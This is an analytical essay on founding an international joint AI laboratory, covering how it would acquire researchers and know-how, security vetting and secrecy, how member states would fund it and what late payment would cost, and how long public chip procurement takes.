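An engineer's skill is hard to separate from a former employer's trade secrets. Engineers may use their general experience in a new job but may not take confidential files or reveal a secret method. In 2018 Uber gave Waymo, a self-driving car company, shares worth about $245 million to settle a claim that a former Waymo engineer had brought Waymo's secrets to Uber. AI companies would have similar grounds to sue if a joint laboratory's first model closely resembled one of theirs. Most international organisations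 are immune from lawsuits in national courts, and a treaty could give the laboratory the same protection. That immunity would not necessarily cover the laboratory's recruits, and it would give the companies a strong reason to lobby against the treaty.

Groysberg's findings also matter most for this route, since recruits would arrive alone at a laboratory with little to support them. Hiring a few famous researchers might not help much. Legal Futures' *Hiring elite lawyers only works for law firms "with other stars"* reports research finding that hiring stars generally did not work unless the firm already had other stars in the same area. A joint laboratory would do better to recruit groups of perhaps five to twenty people who have already trained a large model together. It would need to make each group a single offer with one start date, which few public bodies' hiring rules allow.

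### Absorbing a whole lab

If member states bought an existing company, they would acquire the team, the code and the weights together. Colleagues would keep working with the tools they know, and the laboratory would own the trade secrets, so nobody could sue it for using them. The states would still have to check the company's contracts for data and cloud computing, which may not pass to a new owner without the other side's agreement.

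The joint laboratory's founders could not afford to buy a leading lab, since Anthropic's listing valued it at roughly forty times the three-year budget proposed for a European laboratory. Buying even Safe Superintelligence, which Singh reports was worth $32 billion at an earlier funding round, would use up most of that budget. The founders could afford a smaller neolab, but they would be getting a promising team rather than a working frontier lab.

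States could also take over a company by law and pay its owners less than the market price. This would get them the code and weights but not necessarily the people. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and he had his job back within five days. Staff willing to leave over the choice of a chief executive might well leave if their company with shares became a treaty body with a pay scale, though their threat to leave would be weaker under a ban.

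In March 2024, Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection without buying the company, and reportedly paid about $650 million, mostly for a licence to Inflection's models. A joint laboratory could do the same to keep a team together without a takeover. Groysberg and Abrahams studied more than 40 team moves and found that intact teams have an early impact because the members already know and trust each other. They also warn that an employer can lose money, credibility and some of its existing staff if a move fails. Microsoft's new group released its first large general-purpose model in August 2025, 17 months after the deal. Microsoft had access to OpenAI's models throughout, so it had less reason to hurry than a joint laboratory would.

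The main risk of any takeover would be losing momentum. Rivals would try to recruit the lab's best people during the months in which lawyers transfer contracts and staff decide whether to stay. The vetting that states would require could easily take longer than the sale.

### Contracting the work to companies

MacAskill's plan avoids most of this disruption because nobody would have to change employer. A company that was already training frontier models could start on the project's first run within months. Its trade secrets would stay inside the company, and staff would not each have to consent. They could still object, as thousands of Google employees did in 2018 when they signed a letter against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. Google later decided not to renew the contract.

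In exchange for this speed, the joint body owns the product but not the ability to make another. The draft treaty in Forethought's note gives the project the intellectual property in its work, including the models, and treats passing those rights to a company as a major decision. But it does not settle who owns the methods that a contractor brings with it and improves at the project's expense. A company would be reluctant to give those up, since it would need them if the contract ended.

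The project also has to guard against the United States, where half of its data centres would be. MacAskill proposes to encrypt the weights if this is technically feasible, divide them among the founding members, and unlock them only when two-thirds of the founders agree. That would be a reasonable safeguard for a finished model. But researchers use the weights of unfinished models every day, and if the rule covered those too, a team could not run an ordinary test without the consent of six governments.

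Using several contractors would make the project less dependent on any one of them, but they would have to teach each other. The British universities Collins studied were in a similar position. No laboratory refused visitors, but competitors answered only the questions they were asked, and one physicist said he had "always told the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". Only a government defence laboratory helped everyone freely, because it was so far ahead that it had little to lose. AI companies that expected to compete again after the contract would have good reason to behave like the universities.

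The joint body could reduce its dependence by placing its own researchers in the contractor's teams from the start. In the 1930s the physicist Merle Tuve did something similar when he hired a graduate of the Berkeley laboratory that had invented the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, to make sure his own cyclotron would work. The weapons designers' experience suggests that such training could take years, though AI experiments give feedback much faster than nuclear tests did. The contract would need to clearly require the contractor to let these researchers take part in real decisions, or they would only watch.

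### Know-how inside AI systems

AI systems now write most of the new code at some frontier labs, including Anthropic by its own account, which could make know-how easier to move. Dennis describes an earlier case in biology. When PCR, a method of copying DNA, was new, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Manufacturers later built that skill into a machine that anyone can use with some training. A coding model similarly provides skill for a much wider range of tasks, so a joint laboratory that bought access to one would have a good deal of ordinary engineering skill on its first day.

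AI agents may record some of the skills particular to one lab. They work from written instructions and log what they tried, including the failed attempts that papers usually omit, so their logs may contain some of the kinds of details that Collins's physicists never wrote down. A joint laboratory that absorbed a company would get its logs and internal models, but recruits hired individually could not legally bring either. They might not even be able to use the leading commercial models, because OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models to develop competing ones. An openly released model would avoid that restriction but would probably be weaker.

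It is less clear whether these systems also capture the judgement that matters most, such as when to abandon a failing run or which surprising result to believe. The weapons designers' programs did not capture it, but they only calculated what people had written into them. A language model can learn from thousands of recorded decisions without anyone stating the rules behind them, so it might pick up some of what the failed textbook could not express. A fair test would be for a new team to continue another lab's work with its models and records but without its people. No lab appears to have published such a test.

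Human know-how may also fade as AI takes over the work. MacKenzie points out that skills decay without practice and may be as hard to recover as they were to learn. If researchers at private labs write and read less of the code themselves, each person a joint laboratory hires will bring less of the private lab's knowledge, and the joint laboratory will need the models more. Contracting would not solve this, because the AI system that wrote the project's code would probably belong to the contractor. If the project later changed contractors, it could own millions of lines of code that neither its own staff nor the new contractor's had written.

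## Security vetting and secrecy

A researcher who accepts a job at a joint laboratory may wait months to start, because member states will want to check anyone who works on a model that could help attackers break into computer systems or build weapons. Governments usually do this through a security clearance, an official decision to trust a person with secret information. A private lab can run its own background checks, and its recruits usually start within weeks.

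### How a clearance works

The United States publishes the most detail about its vetting process. Candidates can't apply independently and must be sponsored by an employer with government work. The candidate fills in a long form about past addresses, jobs, debts, relatives and foreign contacts. Investigators then check records and interview people who know the candidate. Officials weigh the findings against published guidelines to decide whether the person is eligible, a step called adjudication. Eligible people can still see only the classified information their work requires, under a rule called "need to know".

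A defence contractor's employee now waits 243 days on average for a first Top Secret clearance, according to ClearanceJobs, a careers site for people with clearances. The paperwork takes 20 days, the investigation 97 and adjudication 126. A Secret clearance takes 197 days, 117 of them for adjudication. The American vetting agency says that AI is greatly speeding up background checks (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). But even if the investigation took no time, the paperwork and adjudication for a Top Secret clearance would still take 146 days.

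Other published figures are lower, mostly because they measure different things. ClearanceJobs' *How long does it take to get a clearance* (2026) gave 227 days for Top Secret earlier in the year, but excluded the slowest tenth of cases. Jones's *DCSA Processing Times* cites a government-wide average of 205 days for Top Secret and 92 for Secret. The slowest cases matter for a joint laboratory because many of its recruits will have lived in several countries, so their records will take longer to check.

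Britain aims to complete 85% of Security Checks, its middle level, within 25 days and 85% of Developed Vetting cases, its highest, within 95 days. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting* (2023) found that the share completed on time dropped in 2022 to 15% for the lower levels and 7% for Developed Vetting. The government now says that it meets its targets. When a member of parliament asked for average times, the minister, Dan Jarvis, did not supply them (Parallel Parliament, *Vetting*, 2025). He has also said that the time depends partly on how complex a person's background is (Parallel Parliament, *Defence*, 2026). Australia publishes its times, and its vetting agency, AGSVA (2026), reports that clearance for access to secret material took 70 days over the past year, exactly the target.

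If these targets hold, a laboratory in Britain or Australia could clear most recruits several months faster than one that relied on American vetting.

### What the wait does to hiring

Suppose a laboratory has 500 researchers and wants 1,000 a year later. It makes about 42 offers a month, everyone accepts and nobody leaves. If each recruit waits *w* months for a clearance, only those who accepted in the first 12 − *w* months will have started by the end of the year:

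staff after one year = 500 + 500 × (12 − *w*) ÷ 12

The wait reduces work by a larger share than it reduces staff, because fewer recruits join and those who join start later. With a wait of *w* months, new recruits do (1 − *w* ÷ 12)² as much work in the first year as they would with no wait.

| Wait for clearance | Researchers after one year | Recruits still waiting | Work by new recruits, compared with no wait |
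|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0 | 100% |
| 45 days | 938 | 62 | 77% |
| 6 months | 750 | 250 | 25% |
| 8 months (average US Top Secret case) | 667 | 333 | 11% |
| 9 months | 625 | 375 | 6% |

The wait delays growth only once, so the laboratory would reach 1,000 researchers after 18 months with a six-month wait and after 21 months with a nine-month one. To reach 1,000 in 12 months despite a nine-month wait, it would have to make all 500 offers in the first three months, or 167 a month. Some candidates would also take other jobs while they waited. If the 200 or so people who join Anthropic every month each had to wait eight months, about 1,600 would be waiting at any time.

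Queues like this already exist on a smaller scale. In September 2026, the American cybersecurity agency CISA had roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance while it rebuilt its workforce after cuts (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*).

Governments can shorten the wait by letting people start work after a quick check of forms, fingerprints and the most useful records, while the full investigation continues. About 80% of vetted American government workers start this way, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026), although only about half of agencies supplied data. The council, which oversees vetting reform, wants this early decision to take no more than 45 days for most high-risk jobs by late 2028. At that speed the laboratory would lose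 only about a quarter of its recruits' first-year work.

Member states might not let people with only partial security checks work on the most capable models. Recruits could start on openly released models, but the laboratory would get less from them. A senior researcher who stayed for two years, as some have at the British institute, and spent the first nine months on open models would have only 15 months left for the main project.

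### Nationality limits

Clearance rules also exclude people. The United States normally grants clearances only to its own citizens, but top AI research depends heavily on people who have moved abroad. MacroPolo, a think tank that studied China's economy, used papers at NeurIPS, a major AI conference, to identify leading researchers and trace their careers. In its *Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, about 42% of them worked outside their country of origin in 2022, down from 55% in 2019. Among those at American institutions, 38% came from China and 37% from the United States. MacroPolo judged origin by where people took their first degree, so it counted some naturalised Americans as foreign. The data also predate the Trump administration's visa restrictions.

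A government can suddenly impose a nationality limit on a laboratory. On the evening of 12 June 2026, the American government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, wherever they were, from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered the company's own non-citizen employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic complied by shutting off both models for every customer.

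The legal basis was export control, which restricts the transfer of sensitive technology to other countries. American rules treat showing such technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export". The letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, required a licence for each transfer and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

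Anthropic and the government disagreed about what caused the export restrictions. Anthropic said it understood that the government had learned of a way round Fable's safeguards, but it considered the method narrow and no more dangerous than what other public models allowed. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after 18 days (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

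Almost a week after the US order on AI models, many of Anthropic's staff still did not know the reason for it, according to NDTV's *"What To Believe?" US Order On AI Models Leaves Anthropic Workers Confused*. Public data don't show how many employees the order shut out. *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump* (Rahman, 2026) reports that the government approved 219 people for the main American skilled-worker visa at Anthropic between 2021 and 2026. That is about 4% of current staff, but it excludes people on other visas and in foreign offices.

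A similar order would do far more damage to a joint laboratory, because the citizens of every member country except the host would lose access to the model they were building. MacAskill's plan would put half of the project's data centres in the United States, so the treaty would have to exempt the project's staff from American export controls. The founders would then have to trust later presidents to respect the exemption.

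### Accepting another state's vetting

An American employee with a clearance can move between defence organisations in about two days, because the new employer accepts the earlier check. A joint laboratory would need its member states to accept one another's checks, even though some of them spy on each other. In 2013 *Der Spiegel* reported that American intelligence had monitored the phone of the German chancellor, Angela Merkel. The United States and Germany would both be founders under MacAskill's plan.

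Relying on an ally's security vetting can let spies in. When British scientists joined the American atomic bomb project in 1943, its military head, General Leslie Groves, accepted Britain's assurance that it had cleared them. One of them, Klaus Fuchs, was already spying for the Soviet Union.

NATO still relies largely on each member to vet its own citizens for access to alliance secrets, and the other members accept its certificate. This avoids repeating checks, but a failure in one country's vetting can expose secrets shared by the whole alliance. Herman Simm, an Estonian defence official whose duties included security clearances and the protection of NATO documents, spied for Russia until Estonia arrested him in 2008.

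NATO's members also hold back some information. American law lets the alliance receive atomic information for planning and training, but not important details of how to design or make a weapon's nuclear components. Members of a joint laboratory would have to share the AI equivalent of those details, because the laboratory would exist to make the models.

Euratom, the European atomic energy community that six states founded in 1957, is a closer legal precedent because its treaty covers secrets from a joint research programme. If the European Commission thinks a result could harm a member's defence, it gives the result a provisional security grade. The members then have three months to request a different one, and the strictest grade requested applies. Only a unanimous vote can relax it. The rule reassures a cautious state because the others can't publish something it regards as dangerous.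 In an AI laboratory, though, one government could use the same rule to keep a safety result from outside researchers indefinitely. Euratom has had less need to test the rule because it concentrates on civilian work and its members ran their weapons programmes separately.

If member states did not trust each other's checks, each could vet every candidate itself. If each of nine founding states objected to 3% of candidates, independently of the others, the laboratory would lose 24% of them (1 − 0.97⁹ ≈ 0.24). With 190 members it would lose more than 99%. Real objections would overlap, so the losses would be smaller, but they would still rise with every new member.

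Bostrom's worry about keeping secrets in a project with staff from nearly 200 countries is strongest for a UN-style body, which would have to choose between impractical checks and accepting clearances from governments it had little reason to trust. The worry is weaker for the smaller designs, since all seven countries in the European Future AI Initiative belong to both NATO and the EU, and five of MacAskill's nine founding countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) have shared intelligence closely for decades.

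The laboratory might also need a security clearance. An American organisation must obtain one before it can handle classified information, and officials examine any foreign ownership or control, including every parent company, according to the National Law Review's *Facility Clearances 101*. Foreign states and investors could own 48% of MacAskill's project, so it would probably need its own security rules in the treaty.

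Vetting also assumes that the governments of trustworthy staff will stay in the project. Leicht (2026) warns in *The Moonshot* that the United States could tempt members to leave a rival project by offering data centres and exemptions from export controls. Those countries' citizens would then go home with what they had learned, without having broken any rule.

### What secrecy costs research

The economist Daniel Gross measured one cost of secrecy in *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (2019). During the Second World War, the American patent office put secrecy orders on about 11,000 applications, in fields such as radar and synthetic materials. The orders stopped the office from examining the applications and barred the inventors from disclosing their work or seeking patents abroad. Officials lifted nearly all of the orders when the war ended. Gross found that the orders reduced later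 inventions that built on the secret ones and made it harder to bring the inventions to market, though they seem to have kept the technology out of public view.

Secrecy would be a serious disadvantage for a joint laboratory that competes with private labs, since outside researchers would not improve on its methods or find its mistakes. A monopoly developer would want some secrecy, because a group attempting breakout could not use the methods it withheld. But it would also lose the help of outside safety researchers who might have built on its results.

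Secrecy between colleagues causes a separate problem. Groves tried to limit what each person in the bomb project knew. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory at Los Alamos that designed the weapon, persuaded him to accept a weekly meeting where scientists could discuss the whole problem. Even so, the physicist Edward Condon resigned as Oppenheimer's deputy after about six weeks, partly over the restrictions.

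In the talk *Los Alamos from Below* (1975), the physicist Richard Feynman describes young technicians who ran punch-card calculators without knowing what the numbers were for. They solved three problems in nine months. Oppenheimer then got permission for Feynman to explain the work to them, and the group solved nine problems in the next three months. Feynman credits the explanation, saying that the technicians began to work at night and invent better methods. The ninefold gain in speed is one participant's recollection, and the group also reorganised its calculations, so it can't serve as a general estimate of how much secrecy slows work.

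Feynman also recalls that workers at Oak Ridge, the uranium plant in Tennessee, did not know how much uranium they could safely store together until Los Alamos insisted on telling them. An AI laboratory could make a similar mistake if the people testing a model did not know what data its developers had used to train it.

Openness at Los Alamos also helped Fuchs to spy, because he worked in the theoretical division and was among the scientists with wide access. A joint laboratory could reduce this conflict between openness and secrecy by protecting model weights and training methods differently. Weights are very large files, so computer controls can stop staff from copying them while still allowing experiments. Training methods are harder to protect, since a researcher can memorise a good idea and pass it on in one conversation. Limiting who hears such ideas would also slow research the most,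 because much of a frontier lab's skill passes between colleagues.

### How far private labs are tightening

Private labs face many of the same threats. In its listing documents, Anthropic warns of state-backed hackers, insiders pressured to share secrets, and spies who might apply for jobs under false identities, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Firms that already do classified work still attract spies. American officials identified about 2,900 foreign attempts to get sensitive information or technology from them in fiscal 2025, and 15% of the contacts came through academic résumés, according to Mondaq's *Defense Counterintelligence And Security Agency Report Reveals Threats To U.S. Cleared Industry* (2026).

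In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND set out five security levels, defined by the attackers each should stop. Level 1 protects against amateurs, and level 2 against skilled individuals who attack easy targets. Level 3 should stop criminal groups and disloyal insiders. Level 4 should withstand ordinary operations by the leading state hacking agencies, and level 5 their highest-priority ones. Nevo and colleagues think a lab would need help from the national security community to reach level 5. They also recommend keeping fewer copies of the weights and letting fewer people use them directly, which any lab can do without waiting for clearances.

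Companies have begun to take such steps. In 2025 Anthropic began requiring two people to approve access to the weights of its most capable model. The Financial Times reported that year that OpenAI had limited office discussion of some projects to staff on an approved list, a form of compartmentalisation. In August 2026, according to Reuters, OpenAI paused internal work on its Astra model wherever that work did not meet stronger controls.

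These measures narrow the gap in daily working conditions but not in hiring, because the companies can still hire foreign researchers without months of government checks. Bostrom's own plan could change that by letting the host government insist on vetting a company's technical staff. Clearing all of the roughly 9,000 employees of OpenAI and Anthropic would not overwhelm the system, since it would add about 6% to the 152,000 cases awaiting investigation at the main American vetting agency in mid-2026. The larger problem would be the foreign employees, few of whom could qualify under American rules. A joint laboratory that accepted clearances from nine countries could hire some of the people those rules forced out.

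## Paying for the laboratory through member states

Staff would make up only a small part of a joint laboratory's costs. The International Center for Future Generations estimates that a European laboratory would cost €30–35 billion over three years, including €4.5 billion for 3,000 staff, about a seventh of the total. Most of the rest would go on chips and the sites that house them, and the member states would have to provide the money.

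### What a frontier lab costs

The Center's central figure is €31.5 billion, or about $37 billion.

| Item | Cost over three years | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | €13 billion | 200,000 superchips at about €65,000 each |
| Buildings, cooling and power equipment | €6.5 billion | €14 million per megawatt, for 470 megawatts |
| Links between chips | €5 billion | A markup on the price of the chips |
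| Staff | €4.5 billion | 3,000 people at an average of €500,000 a year |
| Energy | €1.5 billion | €0.07 per kilowatt-hour |
| Other operations | €1 billion | Maintenance and administration |

The staff budget would cover UN-style pay plus a generous technical allowance. If all 3,000 people cost as much as the average employee at OpenAI's British arm (£2.3 million), the staff budget would rise to about €23 billion and the total budget to €50 billion.

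The capital costs are more out of date. When the Center made its estimate, it compared Europe's plans with the $19 billion a quarter that Microsoft was spending on data centres. Microsoft's capital spending has since reached $45.2 billion a quarter, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. If the laboratory's capital spending had to rise by the same proportion to keep up, €24.5 billion would become about €58 billion, and the total would be roughly €65 billion ($76 billion), or $25 billion a year. So €30–35 billion might still buy the 200,000 superchips, but they would no longer put the laboratory level with the leading companies.

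*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that the four largest builders of data centres (Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta) expect to make capital investments of $720–740 billion in 2026. They spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, and at that rate they would use up the Center's three-year budget in about 16 days. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because much of the capacity serves the companies' cloud customers and not their own AI research.

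Single projects make a fairer comparison. The Center cited reports that OpenAI and Microsoft were planning a 5-gigawatt site called Stargate for 2028–2030, with about ten times the power of the proposed European laboratory. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, plans to spend $278 billion on its Colossus data centres in 2027, according to Finance.ua. That is almost ten times the laboratory's three-year capital budget, though xAI also rents computing power to Anthropic.

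The Center partly answers this by proposing three to ten research programmes on neglected approaches to trustworthy AI, instead of trying to beat American companies at their own methods. €30–35 billion would go further on those programmes. The Center also argues that spending too little is riskier, since few people will use a second-rate model, and that the laboratory could rent out its chips if the research failed.

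Private money could also dry up. PYMNTS calculates in *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* that five large technology companies spent $31.8 billion more on property and equipment in their latest quarter than their operations generated. In a November survey by Bank of America, 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the big data centre companies to announce a spending cut within six months. A laboratory with guaranteed public funds could catch up with private labs during such a slump. But Bank of America itself forecasts that the companies' capital spending could reach $1.16 trillion in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*.

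### How members would share the bill

Treaty organisations usually divide their costs mainly by national income. The UN's formula uses gross national income, population and debt, and it assigns the United States 22% of the regular budget and China 20%, according to The Spokesman-Review's *U.N. secretary general says global body is at risk of fiscal collapse*. CERN also sets its members' shares by national income. The method is easy to defend because every member makes a similar sacrifice, but it makes the organisation dependent on its richest members.

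The sums would be far larger than governments normally pay to such bodies. The UN's regular budget for 2026 is $3.45 billion. A member with a 20% share of a $25 billion annual bill would owe $5 billion, nearly eight times what China paid towards the UN's regular budget in 2026. *Why EU's AI development needs a CERN moment*, from the International Center for Future Generations, notes that even the original estimate equals a third of the budget of Horizon Europe, the EU's seven-year research programme. The updated estimate would equal about two-thirds.

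European governments have pledged money on a similar scale before. In November 2025, European Space Agency members pledged it about €22 billion for three years, or 70% of the Center's original figure. Members can choose how much to put into most of the agency's programmes, and the agency tries to spend each country's money with that country's companies. Spending the money this way encourages governments to contribute more but raises costs, since the cheapest supplier may be elsewhere.

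How long a budget lasts matters as much as its size. The UN approves its regular budget one year at a time, which would work badly for a laboratory because companies order chips and build data centres years ahead. A three-year pledge is better, but most parliaments still vote on the money each year, so a new government can break the promise.

Members can also pay in kind, with equipment or services instead of cash. The United States, which is not a member of CERN, contributed magnets and detector parts to the Large Hadron Collider. For a joint laboratory, a country such as Canada or Norway might offer electricity and land, and others might offer time on their own computers. Governments like this method because the money is spent at home. The drawback for AI is that chips have to exchange data at very high speed during a large training run, which is harder when they are far apart. The Center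 warns that members will want to scatter the computers across their countries, and advises them to accept at most five sites.

### The record on late payment

The UN has recently run short of money as large members have not paid their dues. It ended 2024 with $760 million in unpaid contributions to its regular budget, according to Global Issues' *UN chief warns unpaid dues near $1.6 billion, as budget cuts deepen* (2025). By the end of 2025 the amount had doubled to almost $1.6 billion, and the UN had collected only 76.7% of what it was owed for the year. The United States paid nothing towards the regular budget in 2025, according to Nation Thailand's *What happens if the UN goes bankrupt?* (2026).

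The UN could not cover the gap with a loan because its rules forbid borrowing from banks. Instead, it slows its spending and protects essential costs such as salaries, which take about 70% of the budget (Massoud, 2026, *UN warns of risk of 'imminent financial collapse'*). Singapore's representative complained in a budget debate that the organisation was having to run on 83% of its approved budget, according to a United Nations summary.

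Another rule made the shortage worse. At the end of each budget period, the UN had to return any unspent part of its budget to its members as credits against future bills. If it had a budget of $100, received $80 and spent $80, it owed its members $20 that it had never had, and even members in arrears got a share. In June 2026 the General Assembly suspended this rule for a four-year trial, so the UN will return only money it holds. According to Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026), the old rule would have cost the regular budget $420 million in January 2027. The UN's controller, Chandramouli Ramanathan, compared the change to getting a damaged boat to the coast for repair.

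He also warned that cash for the regular budget would run out by the end of August. China then paid $641.4 million on 1 September and the United States paid $725 million two weeks later, according to The Straits Times' *US pays $725 million to UN*. Two-fifths of the year's budget arrived within about two weeks, some eight months after payment is normally due. By October, unpaid contributions had fallen to $1.46 billion from $1.87 billion a year earlier, and one member owed over 90% of the arrears, according to The New Indian Express' *India voices concern over UN's liquidity situation in 2026* (2026).

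The UN has cut 3,116 posts from its regular budget, according to allAfrica's *'Need for UN Has Never Been Greater,' UN Chief Says*. The proposed 2027 budget covers 11,150 posts, according to *Jimoh Ibrahim-led UN Committee Considers $3.3bn Budget* (Babs-Kufeji, 2026), so the cut removed roughly one post in five. Some of the savings come from a reform programme that the UN might have wanted anyway, but a laboratory that lost a fifth of its researchers this way could not easily hire them back.

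Members can also leave. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international organisations and commissions, nearly half of them UN bodies. The country left the World Health Organization the same month without having paid its contributions for 2024 and 2025.

CERN's problems with its member states have been milder. Spain left in 1969 and came back in 1983. Austria announced in 2009 that it would leave and changed its mind within two weeks. In 1996 the members cut their contributions two years after approving the Large Hadron Collider, and CERN had to borrow to finish it.

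CERN's members are a fairly small group of mostly European countries that joined for one purpose, and Germany, the largest contributor, pays about a fifth of the total contributions. A small joint laboratory would resemble CERN more than the UN in these ways. But CERN's annual budget is well under $2 billion, so its members have never had to keep up payments as large as those a frontier lab would need.

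### What a late payment would delay

Suppose a joint laboratory has a budget of $30 billion a year, a little above the updated estimate, and one member owes a fifth of it. All contributions are due on 1 January, but this member pays its $6 billion on 1 October. This is realistic, since China owes a fifth of the UN's regular budget and paid its 2025 contribution on 29 October.

If the laboratory divided its spending in the same proportions as the Center's estimate, it would need about $17.1 billion for chips and the links between them. Buildings, staff, energy and operations would take the other $12.9 billion, or $1.07 billion a month. The chip orders fall due in January, and the laboratory can't borrow. Its managers have to keep enough cash to cover the monthly costs until October:

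money for chips in January = 24 − (9 × 1.07) ≈ $14.4 billion

That pays for 84% of the order. The result gets much worse if the other members pay in two instalments, as many countries do at the UN.

| How members pay | Chips ordered in January | Ordered in July | Ordered in October | Never ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone pays in January | 100% | – | – | – |
| One member pays its fifth in October | 84% | – | 16% | – |
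| The same, and the others pay half in January and half in July | 33% | 51% | 16% | – |
| One member never pays, and the managers know this in January | 65% | – | – | 35% |

In the third case, the laboratory would spend the first half of the year with a third of the chips it had planned to order, and a training run designed for all of them would take about three times as long. The orders placed in July and October would also go to the back of the supplier's queue. A laboratory with plenty of chips from earlier years would be affected less.

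If the managers had counted on the member's money and it never paid, they would reach October with no cash for salaries, electricity or construction. A UN official told Massoud that non-payment is far more dangerous than late payment, and the same would be true for the laboratory.

The delay would fall mainly on computing power because the laboratory's other bills are hard to postpone. The UN's biggest cost is its staff, so a cash shortage slows hiring, travel and programmes. A frontier lab's biggest cost is equipment, which it can easily put off buying, but doing so slows research the most.

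### How to make the money more reliable

Permission to borrow would be the cheapest protection against late payment. With a bank credit line, the laboratory could place its whole chip order in January even if one member paid in October. It would run out of cash in mid-July and have to borrow up to $2.8 billion until the money arrived, which at 5% a year would cost about $15 million in interest. If the other members also paid in two instalments, it would have to borrow up to $11.6 billion, and the interest would be about $220 million, under 1% of the budget.

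Larger, longer loans could pay for data centres, as they do for private companies. Five technology companies issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24. These companies can repay lenders from their sales, but a joint laboratory would depend on its members' contributions. Lenders would therefore probably want the member governments to guarantee the debt. CERN borrowed €300 million from the European Investment Bank for its collider, a sum its members could easily repay. Guarantees for tens of billions would count against each government's borrowing, and they would give lenders little protection if the member that stopped paying was also the largest guarantor.

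Paying capital in advance would address both delay and non-payment. Leicht proposes that a coalition of middle powers commit most of its money, talent and infrastructure at the start, so that no member can easily pull out when the United States offers it a better deal. He thinks governments would have to fund this jointly, because these countries' capital markets are too small and no single government could pay alone. However, parliaments would have to approve several years' spending at once and would lose their main means of influencing the laboratory, since a government that disliked its handling of safety could no longer threaten to stop paying.

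Investment shares give members a financial reason to keep paying. Intelsat's members invested capital, paid for the satellite service they used and earned a return, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). Members also received contracts in proportion to their investment, but only if their companies' price and quality were competitive, which avoided some of the waste in the space agency's rule. Private investors could also contribute, as they did when Comsat, the company that represented the United States, raised $200 million (about $2 billion today) by selling shares to the public.

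Intelsat could estimate demand from existing international telephone traffic. A joint laboratory would have no such guide, and even the largest AI investors are now spending more than their operations bring in. Investors' returns would also depend on sales, so a monopoly developer that held back its models for safety would have little to pay them, and they would press it to release the models. If votes were tied to investment, poorer countries would have few of them, although some supporters want a joint laboratory partly to give those countries a say.

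Selling services would reduce the laboratory's dependence on members without giving anyone shares. It could charge companies for access to its models or rent out spare chips, as xAI does. To replace the late member's contribution in the example, it would need $6 billion of income a year after the cost of serving customers. Those customers would also use some of the chips its researchers need, and if the laboratory rented out many of its chips, research would become secondary to its cloud business.

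Members could also take away late payers' votes, as the UN Charter does when a country's arrears exceed two years of contributions. The threat seems to have had some effect on the United States, whose September payment protected its vote for 2027. But the payment was less than a fifth of the more than $4 billion it owed, according to KSL's *US plans $725 million payment towards its large UN debt*, and an American official had also linked it to UN reforms. Venezuela has lost its vote and still owes about $38 million, which the UN does not expect to receive because of sanctions and the country's lack of money.

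Two years is too long for an AI laboratory to wait, since private companies release several models in that time. The treaty could suspend a member's votes after 90 days and its access to the models after 180. Losing access would matter more to most governments than losing a vote. The penalty would be hardest to use against the member whose money the laboratory needed most, which under MacAskill's plan would be the United States. If the United States contributed in proportion to its 52% of the equity and then stopped paying, the other members could suspend its votes, but they would still have to replace more than half of the budget while half of the laboratory's computers were on American soil.

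## Buying chips, and how far computing power can replace researchers

Even if every member state paid on time, a joint laboratory would still have to build a working cluster, a large group of chips wired together to train one model. It would need a site, a supplier, a great deal of electricity and some months to find the early faults. European governments have bought supercomputers together, and private companies have built larger clusters for AI. Comparing their timetables gives an idea of how much slower a public buyer is.

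### From decision to first use

JUPITER, at the Jülich research centre in Germany, is Europe's fastest supercomputer. It belongs to the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), through which the EU and its member states buy such machines together. EuroHPC chose Jülich as the host in June 2022, invited bids in January 2023 and signed a contract in October (Herten, Badwaik and Bode, *Building JUPITER*, 2025). At that point it expected to launch the machine in 2024 (Helmholtz, *Europe’s Exascale Supercomputer in Its Starting Blocks*, 2023).

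JUPITER began trial operation in May 2025 with about 24,000 Nvidia superchips (Schöne, *Europe's first exascale supercomputer Jupiter inaugurated*). Researchers first used the machine 35 months after EuroHPC chose the host and 19 months after it signed the contract. In November JUPITER reached its target of one exaflop, or a billion billion calculations per second. The organisers of a linked AI project did not expect full technical acceptance until February 2026 (*JUPITER AI Factory gets underway*).

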